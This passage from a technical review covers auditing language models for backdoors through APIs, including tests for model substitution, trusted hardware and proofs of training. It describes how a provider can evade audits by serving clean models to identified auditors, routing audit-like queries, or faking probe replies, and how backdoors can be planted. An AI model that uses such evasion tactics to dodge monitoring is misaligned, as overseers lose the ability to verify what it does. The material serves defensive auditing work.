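| Full parameters | Pruning or retraining a copy that the customer then uses | Permanent loss of control over copies and safeguards |

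According to Casper and colleagues, supervised access allows every technique that full access does, except copying the parameters. Full access (the last row) therefore adds little for an auditor but a lot for a customer, who can repair the copy and be sure that nobody changes it later.

Few services offer log-probabilities for their best language models, and their policies change often. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) surveyed eleven providers in March 2025. Seven returned log-probabilities in some form, but only OpenAI and DeepSeek gave the 20 per token that DualSentinel uses. Nebius returned none, but later that year *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) collected them from 36 Nebius endpoints, where an endpoint is one model as served by one provider. Of the 710 endpoints that study reached through OpenRouter,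 a service that passes requests on to many providers, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities.

### What each protective measure costs defenders

Owners have published figures on how well their measures stop copying, but not on how those measures affect people looking for backdoors. Most claims about the effects on defenders are therefore inferred from what each defence needs.

Coarser outputs do the most harm. B3D and DeBackdoor improve a candidate trigger in small steps, so they rely on small changes in probability. Suppose a better candidate raises the target class's probability on one image from 0.002 to 0.004. B3D's loss falls from 6.2 to 5.5, a clear sign of progress, but an interface that rounds probabilities to two decimals returns 0.00 both times. For DeBackdoor, the tests with less smoothing show the harm. The other methods in DeBackdoor's row of the table can't run on hard labels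 as designed.

Removing or restricting logit bias, as Cai and colleagues report several major providers have done, hinders defenders much less, because none of the defences in the table uses it. An owner worried about the last layer could make only this change and keep returning log-probabilities.

Rate limits make some methods too slow to be practical, though every method would still work given enough time. At an assumed limit of 60 requests a minute, a DeBackdoor search of 3.2 million queries would take 37 days, and the filter by Fu and colleagues would take 24 minutes to check one image. ICLScan's 20 queries would take 20 seconds.

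Anthropic's classifiers for detecting distillation could easily flag a search for a backdoor trigger, since DeBackdoor sends the same 32 images 10,000 times for each class, with slightly different patches each time. The NSA, CISA and FBI also tell companies to watch for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance, which an auditor with a week to finish might do. Neither Anthropic nor the agencies report a blocked audit, so the risk to auditors is an inference. The agencies also recommend altering answers, and an auditor who received altered answers instead of being blocked might conclude that an honest vendor had swapped its model.

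Identity checks directly affect independent auditors, since Anthropic has tightened them for security research programmes. The checks also let the model's owner identify who is sending queries, so a dishonest owner could serve a clean model to the auditor and the backdoored one to everyone else.

A model's owner can also restrict what a customer can see or edit. Chain-of-Scrutiny compares a model's reasoning with its answer, so it probably works less well when the owner shows only a summary of the reasoning. BAIT and CleanGen stop working if the owner doesn't let customers edit the conversation.

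Bans on training with a model's outputs have a limited effect on backdoor defences, because defenders usually train shadow models on their own data. The exceptions are global mitigation and the defence that Christiano and colleagues analyse, which both learn from the suspect model's answers. A customer who replaced a commercial model with one produced by global mitigation would probably breach OpenAI's ban. A private detector that never replaces the commercial model seems easier to justify.

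In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) urges policymakers to ask how much distillation adds to the threat before they impose new restrictions on models. Such restrictions would also burden auditors, which is another reason to ask.

### Why a passed audit may not last

An audit through an API tests only the model or models that answer the auditor's queries. The owner may update the model the next day for ordinary reasons, such as fixing a jailbreak, or replace it with a cheaper one. Cai and colleagues give the example of a provider that sells access to Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters but serves the 70-billion-parameter version, or a quantised copy, which stores each parameter with fewer digits to save memory. A provider under heavy load may also send some requests to another model without meaning to deceive anyone.

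Changes can also happen without the owner's approval. Chauvin and colleagues cite three incidents in 2025 in which the version of Grok on the social network X ran with a modified system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. The company blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the third. Anyone who can change a system prompt can plant a crude backdoor by adding an instruction to behave differently when a certain word appears. Infrastructure faults at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers in 2025 and went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

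Cai and colleagues also describe how a provider can cheat by substituting a cheaper model. It can send prompts that match known test questions to the genuine model and answer everything else with the cheaper one. It can also mix the two at random and use the cheaper model less when a user's queries start to look like an audit. They studied this routing as a way to save money, but it would also hide a backdoor.

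### Testing whether two services run the same model

A customer who trusts one version of a model can at least check whether the service still runs it. In the test by Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, the customer sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then compares the two sets of answers. The similarity k of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The difference between the two sources is

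MMD = average k within the reference answers + average k within the service's answers − 2 × average k across the two

Suppose two reference answers to a prompt match at 20 of 50 positions on average, two answers from the service match at 18, and a reference answer and a service answer match at 15. Adding the first two averages and subtracting twice the third gives 20 + 18 − 30 = 8. If both sources ran the same model, all three averages would be about equal and the result would be near zero. To find out how large a result chance can produce, the customer shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates it each time.

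With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test's median power, or rate of detecting quantised or watermarked models, was 77.4%, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It often detected fine-tuning after one pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. Gao and colleagues then tried it on 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models in summer 2024, at less than $1 per audit, and found that 11 differed from the parameters Meta had released.

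Cai and colleagues got much weaker results with similar prompts and the same answer length. On smaller models, the test detected an 8-bit quantised copy less than 20% of the time. On larger ones, it caught full substitution more often, but when only 20% of answers came from the quantised copy, its detection rate fell to about 5%, no better than its false alarm rate. Simpler checks did worse. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's style scored about 50% on quantised copies, no better than guessing. Even with randomness switched off, the services' answers to 100 prompts never exactly matched those of a local copy, so a customer who insisted on identical text would accuse every provider of substitution.

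Honest providers also choose different temperatures (how much randomness goes into picking each token), penalties for repetition and system prompts. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, allows for this by judging each answer separately. It runs the claimed model locally and measures how surprising the answer is to that model:

z = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation

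A token's surprisal is minus the logarithm of its probability. An answer's z value is the number of standard deviations by which its total surprisal exceeds the average for the claimed model's own answers. If an answer has a total surprisal of 45, and the claimed model's answers would average 30 with a standard deviation of 4, then z is 3.75. The test first picks the temperature that brings the sum of all the z values closest to zero, which corrects for most of the provider's harmless settings. It then counts the answers with z above 3. If z followed a normal distribution, a batch of 200 answers from an honest provider would contain about 0.3 such answers on average, but the test sets its actual threshold using local runs with 16 to 19 honest configurations.

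An *API-TAIL* audit takes 200 requests, costs less than $0.16 in API charges and needs a few minutes on a graphics card. Across 26 honest endpoints, the false alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When a cheaper model answered 10% of requests, *API-TAIL* detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, while the equality test, recalibrated to tolerate the same honest settings, detected nothing in the settings tried. With ordinary user settings, however, *API-TAIL* never detected the previous release of a Qwen model, served from its developer's own platform, when it answered 10% of requests, and detected it only 7% of the time when it answered 25%. The test also requires the claimed model's parameters, so a customer of a closed model can't run it.

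A customer of a closed model can still compare the service with its own past behaviour. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x" every hour, ask for one token and record the log-probabilities. They average these for each token over two periods, and take the average size of the changes:

S = (1/n) · Σ |a_i − b_i|

For example, if the averages for three tokens move from −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 to −0.55, −1.00 and −3.35, S is 0.20. On 290 altered versions of five open models, this method had an AUROC of 0.915, against 0.670 for the equality test. It could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, but was much less sensitive to LoRA, a common kind of fine-tuning that makes far smaller changes to the parameters. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the equality test.

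They monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, about one per endpoint every 14 months. They counted a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, so they probably missed smaller ones. Of the four providers they asked, two didn't reply and two declined to give details.

Without log-probabilities, a customer can still detect changes to a model by using prompts for which two tokens tie for the top score. At a temperature near zero, a model almost always picks its top-scoring token, but if two tokens tie, it picks either one at random. A tiny change to the parameters breaks the tie. At a temperature of 0.001, a gap of 0.01 between the two scores makes the leading token about 22,000 times as likely as the other. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) finds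 such prompts by sending random ones three times each and keeping those that produce different answers. Three tries reveal three quarters of two-way ties, and for most of the commercial APIs tested, the search took fewer than 1,500 requests. The method matched the best log-probability methods and cost a thirtieth as much as other text-only methods. It requires an API that lets the customer set the temperature.

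Some hosted models offer neither log-probabilities nor control over sampling. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) uses only the reasoning summaries that these services show.

An owner can obstruct any of these tests, for example by recognising the letter "x" and returning a stored reply, or by refusing very short requests. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, though Chauvin and colleagues don't establish why.

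These tests are more fundamentally limited against backdoors because they compare models on inputs without a trigger. They may detect a backdoor added by fine-tuning, since fine-tuning also changes answers to ordinary inputs. A signature check placed beside the model doesn't change the answers or log-probabilities for those inputs, so a service that added one after the audit would still pass.

### The argument for looking inside

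Casper and colleagues argue that query access is not enough for a rigorous audit. A model accepts too many inputs to test them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. They also can't study parts of the system separately, so they can't tell, for instance, whether the model refused a request or a filter blocked it. When they find a failure, they can't see its cause, and the owner may train the model on that example without fixing the underlying fault.

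Casper and colleagues' central point is that a query can prove that a fault exists, but no finite number of queries can rule one out without further assumptions. They give the example of a model that might flatter users according to their politics. An auditor limited to queries can only collect conversations and look for flattery. An auditor with access to the model's internals can train a classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier fails, the model probably doesn't represent that information and so can't act on it.

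"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" describes many black-box attacks as inefficient versions of white-box ones, because they use thousands of queries to estimate a gradient that the model's owner could calculate exactly. It recommends attacks on a model's internal values to find faults, such as backdoors, that are hard to reach from the input. It also recommends that auditors see training data, code, documentation and the results of internal tests.

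Experiments on backdoors support only part of the case for giving auditors more than query access. B3D estimates gradients from queries, and it classified CIFAR-10 models slightly more accurately than Neural Cleanse, so working without gradients required more queries but didn't reduce accuracy. The winning entry in the Trojan Detection Challenge, however, needed the models' parameters. Full access isn't always sufficient, because some backdoors are undetectable even to someone who can inspect the whole model. The stronger case for access may be practical, since an auditor with the owner's records can investigate where the data came from and who could alter the model, which can't be learned through an API.

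Model owners have resisted giving deeper access. Google told the EU in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues quote this claim and call it unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* takes a middle position, noting that query access carries less risk than stronger forms of access but leaving open when an auditor needs more.

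### Letting auditors in without handing over the parameters

Owners worry most about leaks. Casper and colleagues think owners can reduce this risk to roughly the level they already accept from their own employees, and suggest several ways to do it.

One option is a research API, which lets auditors run white-box tests on the owner's servers. Such an API is difficult to design because outputs that look harmless can reveal too much when combined. According to Casper and colleagues, showing an auditor a small subset of the parameters is unlikely to be dangerous, but showing the products of parameters and activations might let someone reconstruct the parameters. They propose a process in which the owner can object to a particular request and someone else decides whether to allow it.

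An auditor without direct access to a model can ask the owner to run its tests. The auditor develops a scan on a mock model and mock data, then submits it for the owner to run on the real ones. To check for backdoors, the auditor could submit Neural Cleanse and get back one mask size per class, which would reveal very little about the parameters. But a dishonest owner could run the scan on a clean model or make up the numbers. The auditor can rely on the result only if it can check which model the owner scanned.

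Auditors can also work at the owner's offices, which gives them the most freedom but requires travel and trust on both sides. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites. Financial auditors also see confidential records, under non-disclosure clauses, professional standards and laws against conflicts of interest.

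### Proving which model answered

Trusted hardware could solve the problem of switched models. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor that the machine's operator can't read or alter. The chip calculates a hash, a short fingerprint, of the software and parameters loaded into it, and signs it with a key that the chip's manufacturer installed. An auditor could examine a model on site and publish its hash, and customers could check that they are querying the same model. A model's owner could also prove the result of a scan this way. Both uses are inferences from what the hardware does.

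Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown from sealing a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on one Nvidia H100. With 64 simultaneous requests, the sealed version produced 943 tokens a second instead of 971, a loss of less than 3%. With one request at a time, the loss was 15%. They consider sealing the most robust protection against substitution, but providers have to adopt it. The customer also has to trust the chip maker and be able to verify the rest of the software, which in practice means the code must be open source. Otherwise, an unexamined program could contain a signature check and still pass as part of the approved system.

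A zero-knowledge proof can remove the need to trust the chip. It lets the owner prove that a particular set of parameters produced an answer without revealing the parameters. Chauvin and colleagues cite a system called zkLLM that takes several minutes to generate a proof of about 200 kilobytes for a model with 13 billion parameters. That is too long for a chatbot's customers to wait for an answer. Searching for a backdoor trigger would take even longer, because each run of the model would need its own proof. If each proof took five minutes, 10,000 runs would take about 35 days.

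Some checks take less computation and require less from the owner, but they also prove less. TOPLOC, which Chauvin and colleagues also mention, uses compact fingerprints of the calculation, but the provider still has to cooperate. *DiFR* (2025), which is about checking answers despite small variations between machines, notes that the equality test and a similar test based on ranks compare overall distributions and don't use a shared random seed. If the provider revealed the seed it used to pick each token, an auditor with the parameters could recompute individual answers, which would make it harder for the provider to hide a few answers from another model.

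All these methods show which model ran. If the approved model has a backdoor, they prove that customers received the backdoor too.

### Proving how the owner trained the model

A proof of how a model was trained could, in principle, rule out some backdoors. If the provider proves that it ran the agreed procedure on the agreed data, it can't have added a signature check afterwards. The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, because tampering with them can be enough to plant a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues give three remedies. The customer can supply the random numbers, the provider can prove that it drew them properly, or several servers can generate them together.

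The last option works even if only one server is honest. Each server first commits to a secret number, so it can't change that number after seeing the others. Once all have committed, they reveal their numbers and add them up, wrapping around at some maximum. The total is random as long as one of the numbers is truly random.

Proving that the whole training run was done correctly takes considerably more work than training. It also suits only a customer who rents computing power and specifies everything else. If the provider chooses the data and the method, as an expert supplier usually does, the proof shows only that the provider followed its own procedure, which may include poisoned examples. Goldwasser and colleagues leave that case open.

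Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *PoTS* (short for proof-of-training-steps), offer a cheaper check for language models, without a cryptographic guarantee:

1. The trainer and the auditor start from the same parameters.
2. The trainer performs one training step and reports the new parameters, the batch of data, the settings and the random seed.
3. The auditor repeats the step but updates only the last layer, or the last few.
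4. The auditor measures the distance between the two versions of those layers and rejects the step if it exceeds a threshold set from honest runs.

The last layer's update depends on the whole batch, so an undeclared poisoned example changes it. In tests on four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, the auditor could detect a batch with 10% poisoned examples in three. For the fourth, a Llama model, detection required 50% poisoning when the auditor checked only the last layer, and less when the auditor checked a few more layers. Adding up to three hidden poisoned steps before the reported one made the attack easier to detect.

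Checking a step took as little as a third of the time of training it. An auditor could save more by checking steps at random after the trainer has reported them. If the auditor checked 10% of steps and the attacker poisoned 20, the chance of checking at least one poisoned step would be

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

The method has major limitations. It needs identical hardware on both sides, doesn't suit LoRA, and Seddik and colleagues tested it only on fine-tuning. It proves only that the trainer used the declared batch, so somebody still has to inspect that batch for poison. The tested dose of poison was also high. Souly and colleagues backdoored models with 250 documents, and an attacker who spread those over a long training run would poison far less than 10% of any batch.

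### What law and contracts require

Most laws on outside access give rights to public authorities. An early 2024 survey by Casper and colleagues covers New York City's requirement for bias audits of automated hiring tools and a US executive order that made developers of certain models share test results with the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, appoint independent experts to do so, and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. An approved outside body assesses some high-risk systems, and Annex VII lets that body examine the trained model and its relevant parameters if all other reasonable means have failed. A loan classifier also counts as high-risk, but its vendor normally does the assessment itself, and these provisions don't give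 the bank that buys it a right to inspect the model's internals.

Signatories to the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, agree to have independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. The code allows exceptions, such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. California's SB 53, also from 2025, requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing their models, but doesn't give those evaluators a right of access.

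Standard API contracts mostly restrict the customer, for example by banning the use of outputs to train competing models. A customer with enough bargaining power can ask for different terms, such as a fixed version of the model, notice of any change, access to log-probabilities, and permission to run large tests from accounts the vendor can't identify. The vendor would then breach the contract by secretly swapping the model, but the customer would still need one of the tests or proofs above to show it had happened.
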